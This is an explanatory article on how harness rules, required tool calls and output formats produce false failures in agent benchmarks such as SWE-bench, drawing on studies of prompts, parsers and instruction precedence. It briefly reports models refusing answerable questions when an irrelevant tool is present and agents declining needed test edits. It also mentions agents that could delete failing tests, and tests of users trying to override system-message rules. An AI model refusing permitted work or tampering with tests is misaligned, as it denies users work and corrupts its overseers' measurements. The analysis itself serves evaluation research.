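# How required tool calls and output formats cause false failures in AI agent benchmarks

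## How an agent benchmark turns a model's output into a grade

An agent benchmark is a test in which a language model works on a task over many steps, running commands or calling other tools, and a program scores the result. One of the best known for programming is SWE-bench, whose tasks are real bug reports from open-source projects on GitHub. Its subset SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that human reviewers checked for clear descriptions and correct tests. The published result is a percentage for each model. A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into commands, send back their output, determine when the work is over and submit the result for scoring. Each of these steps has rules that the model's output can break.

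A run has four parts. The model writes text. The harness, which some papers call the scaffold, is the program around the model. It builds the prompt, runs the tool calls, ends the run and passes the result to the grader. The environment is the computer where the commands run, usually a container, which is an isolated Linux system with the project's code inside. The grader scores the result. Evaluation software often lets users replace one part without changing the others. For example, Meridian Labs' *Mini SWE Agent* shows a function call in Inspect, an evaluation framework, that takes the harness, the container and the scorer as separate arguments.

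Changing only the harness can change a score substantially. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) ran four models in two harnesses each, on 500 tasks extended from SWE-bench Verified. When the agents had to look up each project's guidelines themselves, GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 78.6% of the bugs in mini-SWE-agent and 86.6% in OpenHands, a difference of 40 tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse in OpenHands, fixing 78.4% compared with 80.2% in mini-SWE-agent. The two harnesses differ in their tools as well as their rules, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the rules.

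### One run from prompt to grade

mini-SWE-agent is a convenient harness to follow because there is so little of it. The project's page for version 2.3.0, PyPI's *Mini SWE Agent*, puts the agent class at about 100 lines of Python. The team behind SWE-bench wrote it, and its only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line. The maintainers of SWE-bench use it for every model on the leaderboard that compares models under one setup.

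Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* explains the code and reproduces one complete run. The harness first fills in two templates, a system message with the format rules and a user message with the task and some standing instructions, and sends both to the model. It searches the reply for a command, runs that command in the environment, and appends the output to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model and repeats the cycle. Gulati's task was to test a conjecture about number sequences and find the starting number up to one million that gives the longest sequence. The model listed the files, searched for existing code, then wrote and ran a script that printed 837,799. The loop stopped after the model's fourth reply, which contained a command to print the completion marker, a fixed string that the harness checks for.

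In the last step, the harness hands the finished work to the grader. In Gulati's run, the last command printed only the marker, and the answer was left in the log. In a SWE-bench run, the model must print the marker followed by a patch, a text that lists the changed lines file by file. The grader applies the patch to a clean copy of the project and runs two lists of tests, those that failed before and must now pass, and those that passed before and must still pass. *SWE-World* (2026), which has a language model predict test results instead of running the tests, gives the scoring rule in its prompt: the reward is 1 only if every test on both lists passes.

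The two lists can differ greatly in length. One task in EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic* involves a login form in the web framework Django whose username field had lost its length limit. Two tests must switch from failing to passing, and 77 must keep passing. A patch that fixes the form but breaks one of the 77 gets the same grade as no patch.

### The text that mini-SWE-agent adds to every task

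Everything in the prompt except the bug report is boilerplate instructions that the harness adds unchanged to every task. Bug reports in EvalScope's 50-task selection average about 1,270 characters, and the current SWE-bench instructions are roughly three times as long.

In the 1.x releases, the model wrote its command as ordinary text. The system message that Gulati prints contains the rule "Your response must contain exactly ONE bash code block with ONE command", though the model may join several commands with connectors such as `&&`. The message ends with the warning "Failure to follow these rules will cause your response to be rejected." *Lita* (2025) reproduces part of the 1.x configuration file, mini.yaml, from the project's repository. In that file, the rule is worded "Every response must contain exactly one action" and appears below a six-step workflow that ends with `echo COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT`,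 a command the model must not combine with any other. *Lita* objects that a prescribed workflow of this kind constrains the agent's actions and tool use.

Version 2.x replaced the text with tool calls, which are structured requests that must match a tool's schema (its declared name, arguments and argument types). The schema here has one tool, bash, with one argument, the command. *RSI-Router* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints the full SWE-bench prompt for its own harness, which is built on mini-SWE-agent. One command per reply is now the minimum: "Your response MUST include AT LEAST ONE bash tool call." A section on boundaries includes the line "DO NOT MODIFY: Tests, configuration files (pyproject.toml, setup.cfg, etc.)". To submit, the model writes its changes to patch.txt with `git diff`, without committing them, and inspects the file. It then runs this exact command separately: `echo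 COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT && cat patch.txt`. Dang and colleagues describe the stock prompt in the same terms, and the submission steps also appear in *NINJA* (2026).

The older text format is still used alongside tool calls. EvalScope keeps it for models that cannot make tool calls, and *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) prints a prompt with nearly the same one-block rule for a 4-billion-parameter model. The maintainers of SWE-bench warn that 1.x and 2.x scores are not necessarily comparable. They cite the change to tool calls, though the versions also differ in a sampling setting. They describe later changes as minor, including prompt clarifications meant to keep the test fair to all models. Clarifying the prompt for this reason makes sense only if the wording of its standard instructions can affect a score.

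### A correct fix that scores zero

An invented example shows where a model can lose credit. A small library converts times between zones, and a bug report says it crashes on outdated zone names such as "Asia/Calcutta". The correct fix has three parts. A new file, `aliases.py`, maps old names to current ones. Two changed lines in `zones.py` look up names in that file. A new line in `setup.cfg`, the configuration file that lists the modules to install, adds `aliases.py`. Without that line, the installed library cannot find `aliases.py` and crashes on import. The model works out all three parts correctly.

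The boilerplate forbids the third piece, the change to `setup.cfg`. A model that follows "DO NOT MODIFY" literally leaves that file alone, submits the rest, and fails every test once the grader installs the library. The 2.x prompt is inconsistent on this point, because its list of files to keep out of the patch, further down, makes an exception for configuration that is "directly part of the issue". Dang and colleagues faced this type of conflict in practice. They wanted agents to add tests and make a commit, but the stock prompt forbids both, so they had to remove those instructions.

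Now suppose the model does try to edit `setup.cfg`, under version 1.x, but puts two code blocks into one reply, one for each file it wants to change. The parser accepts exactly one block, so it rejects the reply. Neither edit happens, and the harness sends back an error message. A model that keeps answering with two blocks will reach the step limit (250 by default in EvalScope) with the project unchanged.

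In a third run, the model gets all the files right but its submission fails. It runs its tests one last time and prints the completion marker in the same command. As Gulati explains, the harness recognises the marker only at the start of a command's output, and here the test report comes first. In the 2.x prompt, the submit command must also finish without an error, so mistyping the patch file's name also blocks the submission. The model can try again, but if it reaches the limit before submitting successfully, the run ends without a patch and the failing tests still fail.

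In the fourth run, the submission goes through but the patch is incomplete, because `git diff` shows changes only in files that the version-control program git already tracks, and `aliases.py` is new. Even a model that follows the prescribed first step exactly and names all three files gets a patch with only two of them. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) warns about this in its prompts and recommends `git add -N`, which makes `git diff` include the new file. A patch with damaged syntax also fails, because it can't be applied. In that case, *ExecCritic* (2026) gives the model another try with a clean copy of the project and the error diagnostics, but the stock SWE-bench prompt allows no further work after submission.

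### False failures, and rejections that cost only tokens

All four runs are false failures. A false failure is a run that the grader marks as failed but that would have passed if the protocol rule or its enforcement had been different and nothing else had changed. A protocol rule governs the form of the model's output or the order of its steps, not the content of the solution. The ban on editing `setup.cfg` is a borderline case because it affects the content of the fix, but it counts as a protocol rule because the harness imposes it on every task, whatever the fix requires.

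A run is a false failure if the same model on the same task would have passed the tests under a different rule. Lifting the ban, accepting two blocks, collecting the files without waiting for the marker, and adding new files to the patch would each make the corresponding run pass. If `aliases.py` had mapped Calcutta to the wrong zone, the third run would not be a false failure, because the benchmark would have collected a wrong fix. If the model could not have found the right fix under any reasonable protocol, the run is a capability failure.

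Searching the logs for broken rules finds only some false failures. In the first run, the model broke no rule and lost credit for following one. The term protocol failure covers only failed runs that lost credit because the model broke a protocol rule. The harness's status line is not much help either, because the first and fourth runs are both valid completions, meaning they end normally and submit something the grader can read, whether or not it is correct.

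Rejected actions mislead in the opposite direction, because many do little damage. In the code that Gulati describes, a format error or a command that times out adds a message to the conversation, and the loop continues. The run ends only when the model submits its work or reaches a limit. If the model reads the error message and sends its two edits one at a time, the fix is applied and the run can pass.

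Each format error uses extra tokens, the units in which models read and write text. The total is more than the rejected reply itself, because mini-SWE-agent resends the entire conversation at every step. If the rejected reply and the error message come to 500 tokens on the tenth of 60 turns, the model reads them again on each of the remaining 50 turns, which adds 25,000 tokens. This raises the bill, and it can affect the grade if the run is already close to its cost limit. A run may still pass after a dozen format errors, but a single one on the last permitted step can make the whole run fail.

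### METR's three categories

The 2024 guidelines from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do autonomously, sort failures into "spurious", "real" and "tradeoff" by how easily an evaluator could fix them. METR wanted scores to reflect what a model could do after moderate further training or with better tooling, since somebody might steal a model or improve it after release.

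A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability. A small amount of training data, some harness work or a bug fix removes it, and the same fix works for nearly all other tasks. METR added practical tests for failures that come from a model's habits: an attentive person without subject expertise can spot and correct them, GPT-4 can learn to identify them with high accuracy, and they recur, mostly in the same direction. METR's list of spurious failures includes failure to follow simple formatting and prompts that give the agent wrong information about a tool's syntax.

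A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more work on the model or its tools would help. METR's examples include faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept. A tradeoff failure has an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix may hurt performance on other tasks. An example is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

How a failure affected the score depended on which of these labels it received. METR told evaluators to repair spurious failures even in the final test, by rerunning the task, patching the run and continuing, or counting the run as a success. Real failures counted against the agent, provided the evaluators had made a good-faith effort to reduce them on separate practice tasks. Evaluators could treat tradeoffs either way, repairing them during the final test or trying to reduce them on the practice tasks and counting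 any that remained.

METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the types form natural groups, though it applied them to failed runs of GPT-4o. "Spurious" is also a broader term than "false failure" because it includes refusing on ethical grounds and giving up with most of the budget unused, both of which can happen without any protocol rule being involved. METR also expected evaluators to train a model to follow instructions and tool formats before measuring anything, a step that public leaderboards don't include. The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model in the same configuration and do not tune it to raise scores, so a model's trouble with the format affects its grade.

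## When the harness's standing instructions contradict the task

Whoever writes a harness's boilerplate can't know what each task will need. Sometimes the boilerplate forbids something the task requires, such as the change to `setup.cfg` in the time-zone example. It may also require a step the task doesn't need, such as a web search for a question the model can answer from memory. Or it may tell the model to plan, check and report on its work when the answer must contain only a JSON object (a text format that programs can read). In each case, the model has to break one instruction to follow the other, and the grader may check only one of them.

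### A ban on editing tests

In August 2026 Faros, a company that sells software for measuring AI coding agents, published an analysis of a prompt that seemed to forbid necessary work. *Why AI coding agents actually fail (it's not the model)* covers six models that worked in one harness on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type as SWE-bench. Faros wrote a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for each task and had another language model judge each patch against it, rather than using the benchmark's tests. Each model faced 1,858 requirements, which made 11,148 verdicts in total. The patches met 64.5% of the requirements and failed about 3,960.

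The judge wrote a reason for every failure, and Faros grouped the failures by reason. In the largest group, with 247 failures, agents had misread an instruction or applied it too literally. The main instruction involved was "DO NOT MODIFY: Tests, configuration files", which matches the line in mini-SWE-agent's SWE-bench prompt. But many of the rubrics required new or updated tests. On one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 would not update a test of a size limit, and its patch left that test checking nothing. Other agents wrote good tests in a temporary folder but never submitted them. Faros attributes 52 failures in one project, the vulnerability scanner vuls, to agents reading "do not modify tests" as "do not add tests".

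The 247 failures are about 6% of all failures and 2% of all verdicts. These figures overstate the effect of the ban, which accounted for most of the 247 failures but not all of them. The share was larger for the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, at 63 of its 458 failures (14%). If Opus had met all 63 requirements, its score would have risen from 75.3% to 78.7%. Faros argues that rewording the ban, a single sentence, would be worth more than some model upgrades, but it reports no rerun with new wording.

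Faros also counted 297 requirements that all six models failed, which make up 45% of the failures. Faros treats them as tasks that no current model can do. That may be right for most of them, but all six models had the same boilerplate, so they could also have all failed a requirement because the boilerplate forbade it. Faros doesn't report how many of the 297 involve tests.

### Whether the tasks asked for tests

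Faros says the agents refused work that the task explicitly required. That depends on the task text, and the way SWE-bench Pro was built gives some reason for doubt. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe comparing two consecutive versions of a project. They put the changes to test files into the grader and used all the other changes as the reference solution. The model receives a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of classes and functions that the tests expect. The requirements draw on the tests but describe how the software should behave. Nothing in this procedure tells the model to write tests, although individual problem statements may do so.

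The requirement for tests came from Faros's rubrics, which mirror the changes each project's engineers merged. So in many of the 247 cases, the boilerplate probably conflicted with the rubric, while the task text didn't mention tests. An agent that is told not to modify tests, and isn't asked to add any, has good reason to leave them alone. The benchmark's own reference solution would fail the same rubric items because it contains no test changes.

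SWE-bench Pro's grader would not have penalised the missing tests either, because, like SWE-bench's, it runs only its own tests. A patch with the right fix gets full credit even if it adds no tests. Most of the 247 are therefore unlikely to be false failures on the benchmark itself. Bans on editing configuration files are more likely to cause false failures, but Faros's examples all concern tests, and it gives no separate count for configuration files.

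The rubric may still be closer to what a project's maintainers want. METR (2026) had maintainers review patches that SWE-bench's grader had scored as correct, and the maintainers would not have merged many of the patches. A team that uses an agent for real work could reasonably care about the missing tests even if they don't affect a leaderboard score.

According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the judge sees the task description, the patch and the rubric, but never runs the code. That is enough to establish that a patch contains no new test, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent didn't add one, because the judge doesn't see the agent's reasoning. Faros spot-checked the descriptions of the groups against the agents' transcripts, which helps, but another model had written those descriptions.

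Faros has also found errors in the judge's scores. *The effort halo* reports that one model's patches averaged 0.86 out of 1 even though they had passed none of the benchmark's tests. This bias makes the judge too generous about whether plausible code works, but it shouldn't affect whether the judge notices a missing file. The average of 0.80 for patches known to be correct is more relevant here, because it means that a failed rubric item is not always a defect.

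Other patches fail the benchmark's tests but score well on the rubric. Faros' *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* examines 152 such patches and classifies 23% of them as valid solutions with a different design from the official fix. OpenAI estimated in its 2026 audit that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and one of the audit's four categories covers prompts that mislead the model or contradict the tests. Those contradictions are in the benchmark, so changing the harness's boilerplate would not remove them.

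### Steps and tools the task doesn't need

mini-SWE-agent 2.x requires a tool call in every reply. This costs little on a coding task, where the model needs the command line anyway. A required tool can do more harm when the model already knows the answer, and researchers have measured this with factual questions and arithmetic.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same tasks with no tool, with a required tool, and with a tool they could choose to use. One task asked for descriptions of 500 entities taken from real chat logs, with web search as the tool. A language model scored the factual accuracy of each description from 0 to 1. Required search raised the average score of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B from 0.61 to 0.76. But of the 150 descriptions that scored 0.9 or more without search, 48 (32%) fell below 0.9 when the model had to search.

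Some of these drops are probably noise. Wu and colleagues chose the 150 descriptions for their high scores, so a second attempt at the same question would sometimes score lower even without a search. The bands are also coarse, so a drop from 0.91 to 0.89 counts. The 32% is best read as an upper estimate of the harm.

GPT-5.5 averages 0.85 without search and 0.86 when search is required. Picking the better of the two answers to each question would give an average of 0.94, so required search raised the average by about 0.09 through the answers it improved and lowered it by about 0.08 through the answers it made worse. Random variation inflates both numbers, because the model would not give identical answers twice. Still, requiring a search on every question could leave a benchmark's overall score unchanged while making the model fail questions it would otherwise have got right.

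A weak model can lose far more. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, Llama 3.2 3B chose to use a calculator on 97% of the problems and scored 0.02. It scored 0.14 when Wu and colleagues allowed the calculator on only 20% of the problems. The calculator was exact, but the model often failed to use it properly. A benchmark that required the model to call the calculator every time would mostly measure that failure.

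Some models fail questions they can otherwise answer when a tool is available. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) used 500 easy questions across ten subjects and paired each subject with a tool that could not answer its questions. For example, the model had to name the capital of Australia with access to a tool for looking up data such as current populations. Six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly with no tool and 63.5% with the tool available.

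The loss varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool on only 7.8% of the questions. It correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was available. It seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. Llama 3.3 70B failed mostly by calling the useless tool, which it did on 76% of the questions, and it got 38.0% right. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B lost almost nothing.

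Paturi and colleagues ran each question once per condition, and their judge came from the same family as three of the tested models. Neither weakness could plausibly explain a fall of 76 percentage points. When they added a short instruction saying tools were optional, the models recovered most of the lost answers, so most of these failures did not come from a lack of knowledge. But with that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B used the tool on only 72.4% of the questions that needed it, down from 94.4%.

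Unneeded calls are common in stronger models too. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tested models with only irrelevant tools available and reports a mistaken-call rate of about 20% for top models and up to 37.5% for open-source ones. The right choice in these cases is to make no call, but a harness that requires one rules that out.

### Process steps in the prompt and JSON in the answer

Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, varied the amount of boilerplate directly. Cho built HEAT-24, a set of 24 small tasks on an invented project of twelve files. Some tasks ask the model to edit files, and others ask it to read them and return JSON in an exact layout. Each task came with three different prompts:

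- The light prompt has two lines, a role for the model and the task itself.
- The balanced prompt adds four steps (plan, execute, check, respond) and a list of the files the model may change.
- The strict prompt has six stages, from preflight to report, along with the file list, explicit success criteria and instructions for verifying the work.

Cho calls these three conditions harnesses, though only the prompt changes between them. In May 2026, six models each attempted all 24 tasks once with each prompt, for 432 runs in total. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

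| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 23 tasks with the light prompt, 14 with the balanced one and 16 with the strict one. Nearly all the loss under the strict prompt was in tasks that required JSON. In the two categories that depend most on JSON, Gemini passed all eight tasks with the light prompt but only one with the strict prompt. It passed every task in the two main file-editing categories whichever prompt it had.

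Cho argues that the list of stages leads the model to describe its work in prose when it should return only the JSON. The failure labels fit this account. Gemini and Qwen3.5-122B failed a combined 26 tasks under the two longer prompts, and 25 of those failures were format violations, meaning the output did not parse in the required form. In the other, the model's code didn't fix a failing test.

The labels alone can't establish Cho's conclusion that the models understood the tasks. An automatic classifier assigned them, and it uses "wrong answer" only for output that parses, so a reply with a wrong value and surrounding prose would count as a format violation. Gemini passed the same tasks with the light prompt, which is better evidence. Since only the boilerplate changed, that comes close to showing that these were false failures. Extracting the JSON from the failed replies and grading it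 would settle the question.

Results for Qwen3.5-122B complicate the explanation. This model ran with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before it answers. It failed five of the same eight JSON tasks under the balanced prompt but passed all eight under the strict one, even though the strict prompt has more stages. The strict prompt also states what counts as success, and Cho suggests that this made the required output clearer. Gemini also did slightly better under the strict prompt than the balanced one. The process steps may hurt and the success criteria may help, but no condition had one without the other, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

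The samples are also small, with one run per task and prompt, so each figure in the table rests on 24 runs. Cho's 95% confidence interval is 36.6% to 78.2% for Gemini's 58.3%, and 78.9% to 99.9% for its 95.8%. Gemini's drop is still hard to attribute to chance. Of the 24 tasks, at least nine went from pass to fail between the light and balanced prompts, and at most one went the other way. The finding that Qwen3.5-122B does best under the strict prompt is much weaker, because it passed only one more task with that prompt than with the light one (22 versus 21).

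HEAT-24 is also simpler than a normal agent benchmark. Cho put the full text of all twelve files in every prompt, so the models didn't need tools to find or read them. In a long run on a real project, the opening instructions might have less influence by the time the model answers, or error messages might help it correct its output. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

Removing boilerplate can also make results worse. With the light prompt, Qwen3.5 2B, a much smaller model than Gemini, failed all 24 tasks, 15 of them because it changed the wrong file. It passed 14 with the balanced prompt, which lists the allowed files, even though that prompt caused Gemini to fail nine tasks.

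### Which instruction the model follows

A chat model's system message normally comes from the application's developer, and its user message from the person using the application. Model developers generally intend the system message to take precedence when the two disagree. A model that always followed this rule would obey boilerplate in the system message over a conflicting task, even where the boilerplate was wrong.

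Older models did much worse. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li et al., 2025) tested six models on 100 writing tasks, each combined with six pairs of incompatible formatting rules, such as all capitals and all lower case. One rule went in the system message and the other in the user message, then the two were swapped, for a total of 1,200 test cases. The models followed a single rule 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When two rules conflicted, they followed the system message's rule in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, averaged over several ways of writing the prompt. They also strongly preferred particular rules, regardless of which message contained them.

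*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more controls, which found a wider range. It used 41 pairs of conflicting rules, including JSON against plain prose, and checked the results with fixed programs instead of a judge. All eight models followed single rules at least 94% of the time, so they were able to do what either rule required. When the rules conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model.

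Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both rules in the user message. Comparing the outcomes shows whether a model follows a rule because it is in the system message or would follow that rule over the other anyway. Moving a rule to the system message raised compliance by 45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B, lowered it by 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and made almost no difference for two other models.

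The content of the conflict strongly affected which rule the model followed. A simple classifier predicted the choice with 80% balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, using only the pair of rules, the style of wording and which rule was in which message. A second classifier, which used Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations from just before it began to write, reached 97%. The choice is therefore largely settled before the reply begins, and a harness that checks the reply can only detect it afterward.

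Newer models follow the system message more often. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations five times per scenario. When a user's request conflicted with a format rule in the system message, the models followed the rule 84.5% of the time on average. GPT 5.4 followed it 97.9% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 91.7% and Qwen 3 235B 62.0%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Geng and colleagues, because the rules and requests differ. Many of the users in *IH-Benchmark* openly try to get the model to break a rule, and a model may resist that more firmly than it would resist an honest task description.

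Rules about tools gave less consistent results. Models complied with a ban on one tool 89.5% of the time, but with a ban on all tools only 53.2%. Stronger wording helped in general. On a shared set of scenarios, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system message also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. A third version prescribed the refusal the model had to give, and the average fell to 85.0%, partly because a reply had to satisfy two requirements to pass.

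High compliance with standing instructions helps a benchmark only if those instructions are right. An instruction not to touch the tests stops an agent from deleting the ones it fails. Firmer wording would probably make the instruction more effective, but it would also make a model less likely to edit a protected file when the task requires it. This may be why Faros found that its strongest model had slightly more failures in the largest group than Claude Haiku 4.5 (63 compared with 56), though one run per model is too little to show a trend.

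But precedence between messages doesn't always apply. mini-SWE-agent puts some of its standing instructions in the user message with the task, so both have the same formal rank. The model has to infer from the wording which one its user cares about more. It could point out the contradiction, but models seldom do. In the tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, six of the eight models mentioned the conflict in fewer than 7% of their replies, and the highest rate was 34.3%, for Gemma 3 27B. On a task that accepts only JSON, such a comment would itself break the format.

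## How rules for writing an action reject correct steps

Even when a harness's instructions fit the task, the model has to write each action in a form that the harness can parse. The harness may reject a correct command because the reply has a second code block or lacks a backslash. Most harnesses use one of two forms. In the first, the model writes ordinary text, and a parser searches it for an action, typically a code block with a set label or a line that starts with "Action:". In the second, the model makes a tool call (also known as a function call), which the harness checks against the tool's schema.

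### One command in two forms

mini-SWE-agent supports both forms. Suppose the model from the time-zone example wants to find "Calcutta" in `zones.py`. In the text mode of version 2.x, it can explain its reasoning and then write this block:

    ```mswea_bash_command
    grep -n "Calcutta" zones.py
    ```

To make a tool call, it names the tool, `bash`, and supplies the arguments as JSON:

    {"command": "grep -n \"Calcutta\" zones.py"}

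The shell receives the same command whether the model sends it as text or as a tool call, but different mistakes can block it in each format. A 2026 blog post on cnblogs describes both parsers. The text parser raises a format error unless it finds exactly one block with the right label. The tool-call parser raises a format error if the reply contains no call, names a tool other than bash, has arguments that are not valid JSON, or omits `command`. The table applies these rules to replies that a model might send.

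| The model's reply contains | Text mode | Tool-call mode |
|---|---|---|
| Two commands | Format error, neither runs | Both run, in order |
| Reasoning around one command | Runs | Runs |
| Reasoning but no command | Format error | Format error |
| Only a code block labelled `bash` | Format error | Format error |
| An undeclared argument, such as `timeout` | Does not arise | Runs, without the extra argument |
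| A quotation mark without its backslash | Runs | Format error |
| A command with a line of three backticks in it | Runs only in part | Runs |

The extra argument gets through because mini-SWE-agent's schema doesn't forbid undeclared arguments and its parser passes on only the command. This leniency can mislead the model. EvalScope's version of the same loop gives the bash tool an optional `timeout` argument. If a model accustomed to that version sets `timeout` to ten minutes for a slow test suite, mini-SWE-agent ignores the argument and stops the command at its own limit. A stricter harness would reject the whole call, which uses up a step but returns an error showing what went wrong.

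A line of three backticks inside a command can cut the command short, because the same marker ends the model's block. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial by mini-SWE-agent developers Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, uses a search pattern that stops at the first closing marker. If the model writes a README file that includes a code example, the extracted command ends where the example begins. The parser raises no error because it has found exactly one block, and the shell creates a README that is missing everything from the example onward.

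The code block's label matters too. Version 1.x looked for ordinary `bash` blocks, so if a model quoted a shell example in its reasoning, the parser counted the example as a second command. The unusual label in 2.x avoids this, but a model that defaults to `bash` now gets a format error. In a GitHub thread that callmephilip (2025) opened, another user posted a one-line change that searches for a pair of `<mini_swe_agent_bash>` tags instead. Lieret and colleagues recommend backticks for most models, but suggest trying both styles with small or open-source ones.

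Harnesses also differ in how they handle a reply that contains more than one command. The first parser in the tutorial runs the first block and ignores the others, while a later version rejects the reply. mini-SWE-agent's tool-call mode runs every call in the reply. If an exception stops it partway, it marks each remaining call "action was not executed", so the model has a record of what is left to do. Running only the first command is the riskiest of these policies, because the model gets no error and may continue as though all of them had run.

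### What a rejection costs

After a format error, mini-SWE-agent sends the model an error message and lets it try again. Lieret and colleagues' sample message states that the output was malformed and includes a correctly formatted action. According to the cnblogs post, the 2.x message also includes the reason for the rejection. A capable model can usually correct its format with one extra reply.

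In mini-SWE-agent, rejected replies count towards the step limit because the program checks its limits before it queries the model and parses the reply only afterwards, as Gulati's diagram of the loop shows. Other harnesses may count differently. For example, a small reimplementation in the cnblogs post counts a step only after the commands have run, so a model that never makes a valid call would keep the program running forever. Two harnesses with the same step limit can therefore give a model with formatting trouble very different numbers of attempts.

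A limit of one action per reply also slows down a model that obeys it. Gulati sees a benefit in the limit because it makes the model break a complex task into small steps. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) measured its effect on computer-use agents, which control a desktop's mouse and keyboard by looking at screenshots. On 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, limiting GPT-6 Astra to one action per reply left its score unchanged at 91.6% but increased the average time per task from 127 to 183 seconds.

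That result depends on the generous limit Aggarwal and colleagues set in this comparison, 500 replies with actions per task, which was far more than Astra needed. With a limit of 20, the same rule could stop a model that would otherwise have finished. Another reason the rule did no harm is that Astra followed it. A weaker model that kept sending several actions at once would lose steps to rejections.

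### Whether text or tool calls work better

Lieret and colleagues say that parsing text instead of using tool calls should not affect performance, but they give no measurement. Text has the clear advantage that any language model can write it. The SWE-bench team (2025) used mini-SWE-agent, which was text-only at the time, to switch randomly between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 during a task. The combination scored higher than either model alone.

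The text and tool-call modes of mini-SWE-agent differ in more than the syntax for writing an action, so a difference in their scores could have other causes. In text mode, the model receives a command's output as a user message, while in tool-call mode it receives the output as a tool result. By default, both modes show only the beginning and end of output longer than 10,000 characters, but text mode also adds an instruction to try again with a more precise command.

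Aggarwal and colleagues used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to compare two ways of sending the same desktop actions. Their direct agent used OpenAI's own computer-use calls. The other ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and sent its actions as web requests from a separate machine. At low reasoning effort, Codex scored 75.6% and the direct agent 61.8%. At medium effort the order reversed, with Codex at 67.6% and the direct agent at 75.6%. At high effort the direct agent led by only two points. Codex also manages its own history and decides when to take screenshots, so these gaps aren't due only to how the model writes its actions. The results don't suggest that one form is better for every model and setting.

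### Seven benchmarks on one harness

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger comparison, moving seven agent benchmarks onto one harness that uses structured tool calls and testing 15 models in more than 400,000 runs. It kept each benchmark's criteria for success and compared the new scores with the published ones. AgentBench, one of the older benchmarks, covers tasks such as database queries and web shopping. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, the model acts as a customer service agent and calls tools to change bookings or orders. The table shows some of the largest changes, in percent.

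| Tasks | Model | Published score | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| AgentBench, database | Llama 2 70B | 13.0 | 55.5 |
| AgentBench, web shopping | Llama 2 70B | 5.6 | 54.9 |
| AgentBench, web browsing | Llama 2 70B | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1 | 45.6 |
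| MultiAgentBench, bargaining | Llama 3.1 70B | 72.1 | 38.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 26.6 points on the database tasks. The original benchmark made the model write its actions in a particular text format, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain largely to fewer parsing failures. If they are right, many of the original failures were false, because the model could have answered the question but the parser could not read its query.

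This explanation is plausible but much less certain than the change in score. It is based on reading execution traces, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how many runs failed to parse before and after the move. Besides changing the format, they rebuilt the database tool, which now returns any SQL error to the model so that it can correct the query. The shared harness also has its own prompts, with worked examples, a planning step and advice on what to do after an error. Each of these could raise the score even if the model had never had trouble with the format. Running the shared harness with the old text format, and nothing else changed, would show how much the format contributed.

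Llama 2 70B's score rose by 42.5 points on the database tasks and by 49.3 on web shopping, but fell to zero on web browsing. Zhu and colleagues note that the model had no training in tool calls and has to write the JSON by following the prompt, so it makes more formatting errors. That could explain the fall but not the rises. In the web shopping tasks, three functions for searching, viewing and buying products replaced the original web pages, and this simpler interface probably explains much of the improvement.

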